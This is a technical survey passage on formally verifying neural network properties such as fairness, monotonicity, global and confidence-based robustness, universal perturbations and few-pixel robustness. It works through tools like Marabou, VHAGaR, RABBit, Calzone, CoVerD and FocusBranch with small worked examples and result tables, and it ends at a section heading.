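Checking whether a classifier makes the same loan decision for a woman and an otherwise identical man requires comparing two outputs. Monotonicity also requires a comparison, because it concerns whether the output rises or falls between inputs. So does global robustness, which is robustness over the whole input space. In a local robustness query, the label of the given instance is already known, so one neighbour with a different label is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that a global query has no such reference point, so only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample. Computer scientists call properties that relate several runs of a program hyperproperties, or 2-safety properties if two runs are enough to refute them.

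### Two copies in one query

Self-composition turns a question about pairs into an ordinary query. The user places two copies of the classifier side by side, with the same parameters but separate input variables, and treats them as one larger classifier whose input is the pair (x, x′). A solver then searches for a pair that meets these constraints, where s is the score behind the label:

| Property | Condition on the two inputs | Condition on the outputs of a counterexample |
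|---|---|---|
| Fairness for a protected feature p | x and x′ differ in p and agree on everything else | f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
| Monotonicity in feature i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and all other features agree | s(x) > s(x′) |
| Global robustness, simplest version | d(x, x′) ≤ ε | f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
| Lipschitz continuity with constant K | none | distance between s(x) and s(x′) is more than K × d(x, x′) |

To check that raising A never makes the three-feature neuron switch from accepting to rejecting, we write its inequality twice, with shared values for B and C:

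1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

1.15A′ + 0.95B − 1.05C < 0.52

A′ ≥ A

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 1.15(A′ − A) < 0, which contradicts the third line, so no counterexample exists. The proof covers fractional feature values as well as 0 and 1.

Devos and colleagues used two copies this way for their income and monotonicity queries on tree ensembles, while the monotonicity check on a decision diagram follows two paths through a single diagram. For a neural network, the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive units.

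### Comparisons as computational graphs

Many verifiers take a box of inputs and check a simple condition on the output. Boetius and Leue fit comparisons into this format by adding two small hand-built networks, a generator and a checker. The generator turns each point of a box into the inputs to compare, and each input goes to its own copy of the classifier. The checker receives these inputs and the classifier's outputs, and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when they satisfy the property. The generator, classifier copies and checker form one computational graph, a chart of operations in which each result feeds into later ones. The verifier then checks whether the graph's final output can be negative.

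For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a change of at most ε to each feature. It outputs x and the changed input, with each changed feature clipped to its permitted range. Clipping requires only minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can compute, since max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + b. The checker returns a chosen limit minus the largest difference between the copies' outputs.

In the earlier network y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), changing each input by at most 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2, because the largest effect comes from raising one input and lowering the other. With a limit of 0.2, the checker is never negative. The same reasoning gives a Lipschitz constant of 2 when d is the largest change to any input. The Lipschitz checker takes the inputs as well as the outputs because the permitted difference depends on how far apart the inputs are.

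A fairness query can use more than two copies of the network. If a protected feature has five categories, the generator produces five inputs that share all other features, and the checker tests whether the same class scores highest in every copy. Boetius and Leue call this criterion overly simple because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected feature from the network, which doesn't ensure fairness in practice. Other features, such as a postcode, can still carry much of the same information.

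In their monotonicity example, the generator orders the two values of feature i but mistakenly lets the other features differ between the inputs. The neuron accepts (0, 1, 0) and rejects (1, 0, 1), so this pair would count as a counterexample to monotonicity in A, even though raising A alone never causes a rejection. Giving both inputs the same values for every other feature fixes the mistake.

Boetius and Leue report no experiments, but they note that α,β-CROWN can already verify general computational graphs.

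### Why the simplest global robustness property fails

The simplest version of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε to get the same label. When features are continuous, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. If a classifier accepts u and rejects v, the straight line from u to v can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample.

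If the neuron's features can take any value from 0 to 1, and B and C are both 0, its label changes at A = 0.52/1.15, or about 0.452. It rejects A = 0.45 and accepts A = 0.46. For any smaller ε, two inputs closer to the boundary still get different labels. The property fails for binary features too, because if an accepted instance is changed into a rejected one a single feature at a time, the label must change at some step.

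Fairness doesn't have this problem if the two inputs differ only in the protected feature, since a classifier can pass by ignoring that feature. Some definitions also let the other features differ slightly, so that they cover similar people. The walk then works again if we switch the protected feature at each step.

One repair is to limit how far apart the outputs can move, as in Boetius and Leue's robustness checker. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, object that this doesn't capture whether the label changes, which is what matters for a classifier. A small change in the scores can flip the label near a boundary, while a large change elsewhere may not affect it. Another repair, which Boetius and Leue take from earlier work by Leino and colleagues, adds a label that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs can then get different labels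 if at least one of them gets the added label. Other repairs ignore label changes where the classifier's confidence is low.

### Confidence as a probability

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require agreement only with confidently classified inputs:

for every x and x′: if C(x, x′) and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

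For robustness, C requires each feature to differ by at most its own tolerance. For fairness, it requires the protected features to differ and the others to stay within their tolerances. Only x has to be classified confidently, so both inputs must get the same label even if the other is classified with low confidence.

The confidence, conf(x), is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. A softmax function calculates these probabilities from the scores z₁, …, zₙ:

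probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Athavale and colleagues use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that can't handle exponentials. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on z₁ − z₂, through an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. They replace this curve with 35 straight segments that are never more than 0.005 away from it. With more classes, they also replace a sum of exponentials with an expression based on its largest term. Apart from the small error in the curve, this can change the confidence by up to

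(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

The error is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. For ten, it would be 0.5. The method is therefore limited to networks with few outputs, and Athavale and colleagues give the range as two to five.

They tested fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants, they varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 1 and the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A binary search found the minimum threshold, 0.75 to the nearest 0.05, in 45 seconds.

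The other three networks, for income, bar exam results and reoffending, were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds. This result is less impressive than it sounds for the first two networks. They have two classes, so the higher probability is always at least 0.5, and a property that holds at every threshold above 0.5 covers practically every input, including those beside a boundary. The walk between labels then implies that changing the continuous features never changes the label.

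The fairness results varied more. The network was trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

| Data | Protected feature | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | fair | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | fair | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
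| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | fair | 171 min |

The COMPAS network has three outputs, so a counterexample may result from the approximation. Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample they found for ethnicity, and the network's confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969. It is fair at 0.999, and the thresholds in between are undecided. The guarantee at 0.999 excludes most decisions unless the network is extremely confident in most of them.

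With a confidence threshold, a network can also pass verification just because its confidence is low. Dividing all of a network's final scores by 100 changes no label, but it pulls the probabilities so close together that the network might never reach 0.75. It would then pass at that threshold without being any more robust. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and point to separate research on calibration, which aims to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

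### Confidence as a lead over the other classes

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measure confidence without softmax, as the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. They then ask for the smallest confidence at which the classifier is safe from a given kind of change:

the smallest δ such that, for every x with confidence at least δ and every permitted change, the label stays the same.

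For the neuron with continuous features, let the confidence in "accept" be the margin above the threshold. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.1 × (1.15 + 0.95 + 1.05) = 0.315, so accepted inputs with a margin of at least 0.315 are safe. No smaller bound works, because an input such as A = B = 0.5 with C just above 0.205 has a margin slightly below 0.315 and can lose all of it. With two classes, a lead of 0.315 corresponds to a softmax probability of about 0.58, so the two definitions of confidence set the same kind of limit. With more classes they can disagree, because softmax depends on all the scores.

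The tool VHAGaR searches for the most confidently classified input that a permitted change can still push into another class. This is a maximisation problem that a mixed-integer solver can handle. The classifier's confidence in any input that is successfully attacked is a lower bound on δ, and the solver's proofs give an upper bound. If the solver runs out of time, the user still gets an interval that contains δ.

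The encoding contains one copy of the network for the original image and one for the changed image. VHAGaR reduces the extra work by recording how values in the two copies are related. In one example, an attacker blackens a corner pixel of a 4-by-4 image. Three of the four units in the first layer don't receive that pixel, so their values are the same in both copies, and the solver needs to decide only once whether each is active.

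VHAGaR also runs an attack on up to 10,000 inputs at once before it calls the solver. The most confident input that the attack flips gives a first lower bound. If a unit is active, or inactive, in more than 95% of the successful attacks, VHAGaR passes that setting to the solver as a suggested starting point. A wrong suggestion can slow the solver but can't make the result unsound.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. The permitted changes included small changes to every pixel, changes in brightness or contrast, black squares, altered patches, shifts and rotations. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which they had extended to search for the minimum. VHAGaR was about 131 times faster than Marabou and 79 times faster than its own encoding without the links and the attack.

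One test was to find how confidently a network could label a digit image "2" and still change its answer to "3" when a black square of 3 by 3 pixels covered the centre. VHAGaR found the exact bound. Marabou left a gap of 86.6, and sampling, which can give only a lower bound, reached about a third of the true value.

Like an unweighted count, the bound covers meaningless noise as well as real images. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen note that excluding the noise would require a formal description of meaningful images, which generally doesn't exist. Bounds for different networks are also hard to compare, since multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies its bound by 10.

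### Larger networks and training for fairness

According to Boetius and Leue, verifying global robustness was infeasible with the tools available in 2017. They cite a 2020 method for certifying fairness and a 2022 method for global robustness as evidence that such guarantees had become feasible.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states that global robustness verifiers can handle networks of at most tens of neurons, while local ones can handle thousands. This fits Athavale and colleagues' networks, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen had already tested a network with 2,077 neurons under their own definition. The difficulty also depends on the kind of change, because a small black square leaves many units equal in both copies of the network, whereas a slight change to every pixel can alter all of them. The 2026 paper introduces a method that uses zonotopes,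 symmetric shapes with flat sides that can enclose a network's possible values, and reports that it outperforms the previous best method for confidence-based robustness.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses branch and bound to verify the version of global robustness that limits how much the outputs can differ for any pair of nearby inputs in a box.

Fairness research has also moved towards training. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes fairness for one person from fairness for every input in a domain. Because verification doesn't make an unfair network fairer, the paper proposes a training method that produces networks with certified fairness.

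### One change that must work on many inputs

An attacker who wants to fool a camera with a sticker can't design a new sticker for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that causes errors when added to many inputs. The verification query is to find the lowest accuracy that any one permitted change can cause on a set of k inputs, which requires k copies of the network.

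Checking each input separately can greatly overstate the danger when an attacker must change every input in the same way. Suppose a classifier accepts numbers of at least 0.5, and the attacker can add the same number t, between −0.15 and 0.15, to the inputs 0.6 and 0.4. Adding t = −0.15 flips the first label and t = 0.15 flips the second, so separate checks can't guarantee any accuracy above 0%. But no single t flips both labels, so the worst-case accuracy is 50%.

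Averaging the two margins proves this. The first input has a margin of 0.1 + t and the second has a margin of 0.1 − t, so their average is 0.1 whatever t is, and at least one margin is always positive. Relational verifiers apply the same argument to networks, but they use linear lower bounds instead of exact margins and weight these bounds to get the best result.

An earlier verifier, RACoon, links the copies in this way but never splits the problem. α,β-CROWN splits it but treats each input separately. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, presented at a 2024 conference, combine the two ideas with two kinds of search:

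1. **Strong bounding** splits on ReLUs in several copies together and calculates a joint bound for each part. This can prove that no single change fools all the inputs in a group.
2. **Strong branching** splits each copy separately to tighten its linear bounds. If there is time for 1,000 parts and three copies, each copy gets about 333 parts, while joint splitting divides each copy into only about ten.

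A mixed-integer solver then combines the results, using a yes-or-no variable for each input that might fail. Each successful proof about a group adds the constraint that at least one member keeps its correct label. RABBit leaves out any input that it can verify individually.

Suresh and colleagues ran RABBit on ten sets of 50 correctly classified images per network, with a limit of 50 minutes per set. These are some of the accuracies the tools could guarantee against any single change. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and DiffAI and SABR are training methods for improving robustness.

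| Network | Largest change per pixel | Best separate checks | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, standard training | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 61.6% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| Digits, small, standard training | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Digits, small, SABR | 0.15 | 60.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |

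The largest gain, 4.8 percentage points, equals 24 of the 500 images. In all five rows, separate checks with splitting did better than RACoon, which links bounds but doesn't split, so splitting contributed more than linking in these tests. RABBit needs both to get the best results.

These figures are lower bounds, so the true worst-case accuracies may be higher. RABBit is sound but incomplete, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. Even a verifier that is complete for single inputs is incomplete for questions that link several inputs.

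### Rules and monotonicity for Bayesian networks

Copies also work for other classifiers. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) use the 2019 method of Shih, Choi and Darwiche to compile a Bayesian network into a decision diagram. They then translate the diagram into a SAT formula, with variables for the diagram's nodes and edges and clauses that allow only one active path from the root to an endpoint.

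The first query checks an if-then rule, such as "if income is at least medium and debt is low, then approve". It concerns only one input, so it needs only one copy. One could also answer it by following only the permitted edges of the diagram, but a formula is easier to combine with the logical description of a larger system.

The second query asks whether the label depends monotonically on one feature when some other features have fixed values. Either direction is acceptable, so the label can change at most once as the feature rises. Two inputs can't refute this, because a single change in either direction is allowed. The query therefore uses three copies, with

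xᵢ < x′ᵢ < x″ᵢ,

and looks for labels that go from low to high to low, or from high to low to high. A bank would violate the property if it approved poor and wealthy applicants but refused those with average assets.

Stepka and colleagues tested networks with 3 to 76 nodes. Compilation took between 2 seconds and almost 5 minutes, and queries took at most 6.6 seconds on average. They also trained ten networks on about 7,000 credit records and checked them against 11 expert rules. Test accuracy was a poor guide to which networks obeyed the rules. The network that obeyed the most rules, seven, was 72.3% accurate, while the most accurate network, at 72.4%, obeyed only one. Five networks obeyed none.

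The monotonicity query fixed five features to describe an applicant with high net worth, no debt and an excellent payment history, and let assets vary. Seven networks passed and three failed, including the one that satisfied the most rules. A pass can mean little, because a network that gave this applicant the same label at every level of assets would also pass.

The published algorithm doesn't require the five remaining features, such as age and income, to have the same values in all three copies. A label could therefore change because of age rather than assets. The seven passes still hold, because a proof that covers differing values also covers equal ones. Finding out whether assets caused the three failures would require adding the missing equalities and running the query again.

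## Splitting one question into many verifier calls, 2021 to 2026

Most verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a simple condition on the outputs. One way to handle a more difficult question is to attach small networks to the classifier, as Boetius and Leue do for comparisons. Another is to split the question into several that the verifier already accepts. Branch and bound does this inside a verifier, and Devos and colleagues do it by dividing a tree ensemble's input space. Splitting the question outside the verifier makes it possible to use an existing tool without changing its code.

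For the separate answers to form a proof, the cases must cover every possible violation. If the verifier then rules out each case, no violation exists. The cases can overlap, which takes extra time but doesn't weaken the proof. A case can also include inputs that don't violate the original property, but then we have to check whether any counterexample violates that property.

### One call per rival class

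Suppose a classifier calculates scores y₁ to y₁₀ for ten classes, and an image's label is class 1. A change to the image can flip the label only if

y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁ or … or y₁₀ ≥ y₁.

This gives nine verifier calls, one for each rival class. Deng and colleagues write the same condition by requiring the smallest of the nine margins to stay above zero. If the verifier proves that all nine margins stay above zero, the classifier is locally robust. If it proves only seven and runs out of time on the other two, we know that any change of label must be to one of those two classes.

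The split works because the possible violations are joined by "or". Any input that satisfies "V or W" satisfies at least one of them, so we can search for each separately. With "V and W", separate searches may return two different inputs, neither of which satisfies both. This can happen with the three-tree ensemble that never predicts class 0, because class 0 beats each of its two rivals on some input but never both on the same input. Separate searches can still show that "V and W" is impossible if one of them proves that V or W is impossible on its own.

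Conditions that mix "and" with "or" can require very many calls. Suppose a violation must satisfy 20 requirements, each of the form "V or W". Removing every "or" takes one call for each way of choosing V or W in all 20 requirements, which is 2²⁰ calls (about a million).

In the VNN-LIB format, a query describes the violation to look for, and its output condition can mix "and" with "or". But according to *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025), most leading verifiers work best when the output condition contains only "and" or only "or". The shared format lets users send one query to many tools, though some may not handle it well.

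### A grammar for output conditions

Afzal and colleagues define a small grammar, a set of rules for building output conditions:

- A linear expression multiplies each score by a number and adds the results and a constant, as in 2y₁ − y₂ + 3.
- A confidence condition compares the softmax probability of a class with a number, as in "the probability of class 4 is below 80%".
- An output condition is a linear expression with "> 0" or "≥ 0", a confidence condition, or two output conditions joined by "and" or "or".

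Because the last rule refers to itself, users can build conditions of any length. One example is relaxed robustness, which ignores label changes that the network makes with low confidence:

for every x′ within distance ε of x: f(x′) = f(x), or the confidence in f(x′) is below τ.

Because softmax contains exponentials, Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence condition with one on the scores. Suppose the confidence threshold τ is 80%. If the top score yᵢ exceeds the second-highest score yⱼ by less than ln 4 (about 1.386), then e^(yⱼ − yᵢ) is greater than 1/4, so the probability of class i is less than 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80%, whatever the other scores are.

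A label change can thus reach 80% confidence only if the new class leads every other class by at least 1.386. With ten classes, we can look for such a change in nine calls, one for each possible new class. Each call joins nine inequalities with "and", which a verifier can handle in a single query. If the verifier rules out such a change in all nine calls, the network satisfies relaxed robustness.

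A counterexample needs another check because, with ten classes, a lead of 1.386 guarantees a probability of only 1/(1 + 9/4), or about 31%. This minimum occurs when all nine rivals are equally close behind. We run the network on the counterexample and calculate the actual confidence to find out whether it is valid.

In one of Afzal and colleagues' examples, a network labels an image "horse" with 85.64% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 changes the label to "deer", with only 24.13% confidence against 20.42% for "horse". The scores differ by ln(24.13/20.42), or about 0.17, far less than 1.386. An ordinary verifier would report the network as non-robust for this image, but the relaxed property holds at the 80% threshold.

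The grammar can also express strong robustness and top-k robustness. Strong robustness forbids a large fall in confidence even if the label stays the same, as when a small change to a picture of a ship lowers the confidence in "ship" from 96.17% to 22.21%. Top-k robustness requires the k highest-scoring classes to remain the same set. With k = 2, a digit whose label changes from 7 to 9 still passes if those two classes have the highest scores before and after the change.

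### Putting the logic into the network

Splitting a complicated condition into clauses can create too many calls, and Afzal and colleagues also object that the verifier can't use what it learns from one clause in another. They instead add layers to the network that calculate whether the condition holds. Consider the sum

relu(e₁) + relu(e₂) + … + relu(eₙ),

where each e is a linear expression in the network's scores. The sum is 0 exactly when every e is at most 0, which gives "and". It is positive exactly when at least one e is positive, which gives "or".

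The value 0 means "true" in an "and" but "false" in an "or", so when one is nested inside the other, the added layers convert between the two meanings by subtracting the result from a constant before passing it on. The number of added units grows in proportion to the length of the condition, so there is no need to write out the million clauses of the earlier example.

The conversion leaves a small tolerance, so an input that narrowly satisfies the property may still count as a counterexample. A proof for the extended network, however, always holds for the original property. With the tolerance set to 0.0001, Afzal and colleagues saw no false counterexamples in their experiments.

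They ran 8,870 queries, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. On digit networks, Marabou solved more queries with the added layers than with the conditions written directly as constraints, and α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better still. Part of the gain comes from the added layers making α,β-CROWN usable, since it has no interface for entering such conditions directly. The comparison doesn't show whether one extended network is faster than a separate call for each clause when there are few clauses.

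A similar trick turns a general property into a robustness problem, as Shriver and colleagues did in 2021. Suppose we want to prove that the three-feature neuron never accepts when A is at most 0.3 and B is at most 0.1, with all features between 0 and 1. We replace the features by

A = 0.3z₁, B = 0.1z₂, C = z₃,

where each z ranges from 0 to 1. The neuron then accepts when 0.345z₁ + 0.095z₂ − 1.05z₃ ≥ 0.52. It rejects the centre, where every z is 0.5, and every permitted input lies within 0.5 of that centre. The property is therefore the same as local robustness at the centre for a distance of 0.5. It holds, because the left side can't exceed 0.44.

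If the input condition covers several separate boxes, each box becomes its own robustness problem. If the output condition is complicated, layers added to the network can reduce it to two labels, "satisfied" and "violated". Tools built only for robustness, including attacks such as projected gradient descent, can then work on the problem.

### Searching for the largest safe perturbation

An ordinary robustness query uses a distance ε that someone has to choose beforehand. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, look instead for the critical ε of each image:

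the largest ε such that every input within distance ε of x gets the correct label.

Distance here means the largest change to any pixel. If the label cannot change within some distance, it cannot change within any smaller one, so a verifier can find the critical ε by binary search, as it does for the minimum change. But one slow call can delay the whole search, because the next value to try depends on its result.

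Bosman and colleagues therefore run several calls at once. They search 200 values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. With two calls, the search starts at about 0.133 and 0.267. If the call at 0.133 finds a counterexample, the call at 0.267 can stop, because the same counterexample lies within 0.267. If the call at 0.267 proves safety, the call at 0.133 can stop. If instead the call at 0.133 proves safety or the call at 0.267 finds a counterexample, the search narrows the range and starts a new call while the other one continues.

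They tested this on 12 fully connected networks for handwritten digits, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network misclassified. Each call had a one-hour limit. These are the averages per training image:

| Calls at once | Calls needed | Elapsed time | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 163 min | 169 min |
| 2 | 11.8 | 112 min | 213 min |
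| 4 | 18.3 | 93 min | 326 min |
| 8 | 28.5 | 74 min | 454 min |
| 16 | 22.5 | 98 min | 261 min |

Running eight calls at once gave the shortest wait but used almost three times as much processor time as running one. With 16, the wait was longer, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each call having less memory available.

Some calls ended without an answer. If the verifier proves safety at 0.003, returns no result at 0.005 and finds a counterexample at 0.007, the method reports 0.003 as a lower bound. Such gaps affected 61 of 2,301 cases. In the rest, the method found the critical ε to within one step of 0.002.

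In these results, which of two networks was more robust depended on the distance ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust for all of the training images it classified correctly, and the other for 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust for 49% and the second for 66%.

Bosman and colleagues also tested whether each network's critical values follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. The test did not reject this hypothesis for 11 of the 12 networks. If the pattern held generally, a developer could verify a few images and estimate how the network would behave on others. But with at most 100 images per network, the result is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Most of the networks trained to resist attacks didn't follow the pattern, so such estimates may not work for them.

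They found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. An image that is hard to flip in one network also tends to be hard to flip in another, although this correlation is weaker for test images (average rank correlation 0.39) than for training images (0.55). For larger networks that classify colour photographs and traffic signs, complete verification often took too much computation to give precise distributions.

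### Covering every set of pixels

Suppose we want to prove that no change to three pixels, however large, can flip an image's label. If we know which three pixels may change, the question is an ordinary box query, with those pixels ranging from black to white and the others fixed. But an image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three. At a thousand calls per second, checking them all would take 22 hours. For five pixels, it would take about 77 years.

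*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone, a verifier from 2023, reduces the number of calls. If no change to a particular set of 80 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any three of them can either. One proof for an 80-pixel set therefore covers all 82,160 sets of three pixels within it.

Dividing 80 million by 82,160 shows that we need at least 974 such sets. The true minimum is higher, because some sets of three must appear more than once. We can see this by counting in stages:

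1. Take any two pixels. Each of the other 782 must appear with them in some set, and a set that contains the pair has room for 78 others. Since 782/78 is just over 10, at least 11 sets must contain the pair.
2. Take any one pixel. It forms a pair with each of 783 others, and each pair needs at least 11 sets. A set that contains the pixel contains 79 of these pairs, so at least 783 × 11/79 sets contain the pixel, which rounds up to 110.
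3. All 784 pixels need at least 110 sets each, and each set holds 80 pixels. This requires at least 784 × 110/80 = 1,078 sets.

This is the Schönheim bound, the best general lower limit known. A collection of sets that covers every group of t pixels is called a covering design. The Fano plane is a small example with seven points and t = 2:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

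Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one of the seven sets, so no design with sets of three could be smaller. Finding the smallest design is an unsolved problem for most numbers of pixels.

Larger sets mean fewer calls, but the verifier is less likely to prove them safe. To choose the sizes, Calzone draws 400 random sets of each size up to 99 and measures how often a fast but incomplete verifier succeeds and how long it takes. It then calculates which sequence of sizes should give the shortest total time, including the time to deal with failures.

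### When a set fails

The verifier may fail on a set of 80 pixels even when no three of them can flip the label. Its bounds may be too loose, or a flip may require changing more than three pixels. The neuron is an example of the second case. Suppose we want to prove that no single change to (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 0) flips its label. If all three features may change, the check fails, because the neuron rejects (0, 0, 0). Checking A, B and C separately succeeds all three times, which proves the property.

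Calzone handles a failed set in the same way. It covers the groups of t pixels inside the failed set with smaller sets and checks those. For t = 3, replacing an 80-pixel set with 20-pixel sets takes at least 73 of them. If a smaller set fails, Calzone splits it again. When a set has only t pixels left, Calzone gives it to a complete mixed-integer verifier, and any counterexample flips the label by changing at most t pixels. If no set remains, Calzone has proved that no t pixels can flip the label.

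Calzone's running time depends most on its first design, and its designs were far from optimal. For 784 pixels, they averaged four times as many sets as the Schönheim bound for t = 4 and more than eight times as many for t = 5. Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change.

Shapira and colleagues improve on this with CoVerD. Mathematicians know how to build very small designs from finite geometries such as the Fano plane, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. CoVerD takes a design with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the extra points from every set. If an image had only four pixels, deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the Fano plane would leave

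{1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4}, {1}, {2}, {1,3}.

Every pair of the remaining pixels is still in some set, because deleting 5, 6 and 7 removes none of those pixels. The single-pixel sets cover no pairs, so CoVerD can skip them.

For real images the designs are much larger. One that CoVerD uses for t = 5 has 1,508,598 points and the same number of sets, each with 88,741 points. Only 784 of the points stand for pixels, so the average set shrinks to 784 × 88,741/1,508,598, or about 46 pixels. About 1.5 million sets cover all 2.4 trillion groups of five pixels. Storing the full design would take 124 GB, so CoVerD builds the sets one at a time and deletes the extra points from each as soon as it is built.

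The resulting sets differ in size, so the Schönheim bound for sets of equal size doesn't limit them. On average, CoVerD's designs had 8% fewer sets than that bound for t = 4 and 15% fewer for t = 5. CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five, and it verified some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

### Limiting the changes inside each set

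Both tools let every pixel in a set change at once, although the original question allows only t changes. This makes each check harder than necessary. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) keeps the limit of t changes when calculating bounds.

For a linear function, the t most damaging changes give the worst case, as in the greedy algorithm for a single neuron. At (1, 1, 0), the neuron's lowest margin is −1.57 if all three features may change, so the check fails. If only one may change, the lowest margin is 0.43, and the check succeeds without splitting.

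For a network, the verifier first bounds the output by linear functions and then applies the same rule. Adding this step to CoVerD made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

In FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues add another way to divide the problem. They first bound the output over all images with at most t changed pixels. If the bound is inconclusive, they can create one case per pixel, requiring that pixel to be among those changed. With t = 5 and 784 pixels, proving one case settles about 15.5 billion groups of five pixels. If a case remains inconclusive, they require another pixel to be among those changed as well, and so on.

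More generally, each case consists of a set of pixels S and a number l, and allows at most t − l changes outside S. Suppose an image has eight pixels, t is 4, S contains pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, and l is 2. Changing pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 fits this case because only two of them are outside S, but changing 2, 4, 5 and 7 doesn't because three are.

To bound a linear function when exactly t pixels change, FocusBranch takes the l largest effects inside S and then the t − l largest among all remaining pixels. A case that specifies particular pixels excludes some of the worst combinations, which gives tighter bounds inside the network. FocusBranch can also split S with covering designs, as CoVerD does. It first tests sample cases to estimate which starting method will be fastest.

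Deng and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers with 384 to 34,688 neurons, mostly on 100 images each. They first ran an attack to find images whose labels could change within the limit and excluded these. Adding up their results for the remaining images gives:

| Pixels that may change | Remaining images | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
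| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

The table counts each image once per network. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network, which was tested only with three pixels. For five pixels, CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases, and the version with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds proved 375.

Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from checking many cases together on graphics processors, which the improved CoVerD can't do. How it splits the problem into cases also matters. On one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 images with both ways of splitting, 56 with covering designs alone and 49 when it could only add required pixels. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains hard and that they tested only networks with at most tens of thousands of neurons.

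### What a nearby flip point can show

A flip point is an input on the boundary between two labels. Searching for the flip point nearest to x is often much faster than proving that a whole region is safe, but it gives only an upper bound on the distance from x to the boundary, because the search may miss a nearer flip point.

If the earlier network y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) accepts when y is at least 0.6, it rejects (0.5, 0.4), where y = 0.1. A search that lowers x₁ and raises x₂ reaches the boundary at (0.15, 0.75), after changing each input by 0.35. Small adjustments around that point don't lead to a smaller change that flips the decision. But raising x₁ and lowering x₂ reaches the boundary at (0.75, 0.15), after changing each input by only 0.25. To prove that 0.25 is the minimum, a verifier has to show that no smaller change flips the decision.

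Attacks that try to change as few pixels as possible have the same limitation. Each success gives only an upper bound on r(x), the minimum number of pixels that must change. A proof that t pixels are not enough gives the lower bound r(x) ≥ t + 1.

Deng and colleagues applied both the attack and FocusBranch to one network with 512 neurons, which classified all 100 test images correctly. The attack changed the classification of 54 images by altering at most six pixels. FocusBranch proved that for another 29, at least seven pixels must be altered. The remaining 17 are undecided, and the attack's failure on them does not prove that they are robust.

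With a limit of three pixels, the attack flipped ten images on this network and FocusBranch proved the other 90 robust, so none were undecided. The attack also avoided some unproductive work, since FocusBranch isn't designed to find counterexamples quickly.

### Verifying similar inputs together

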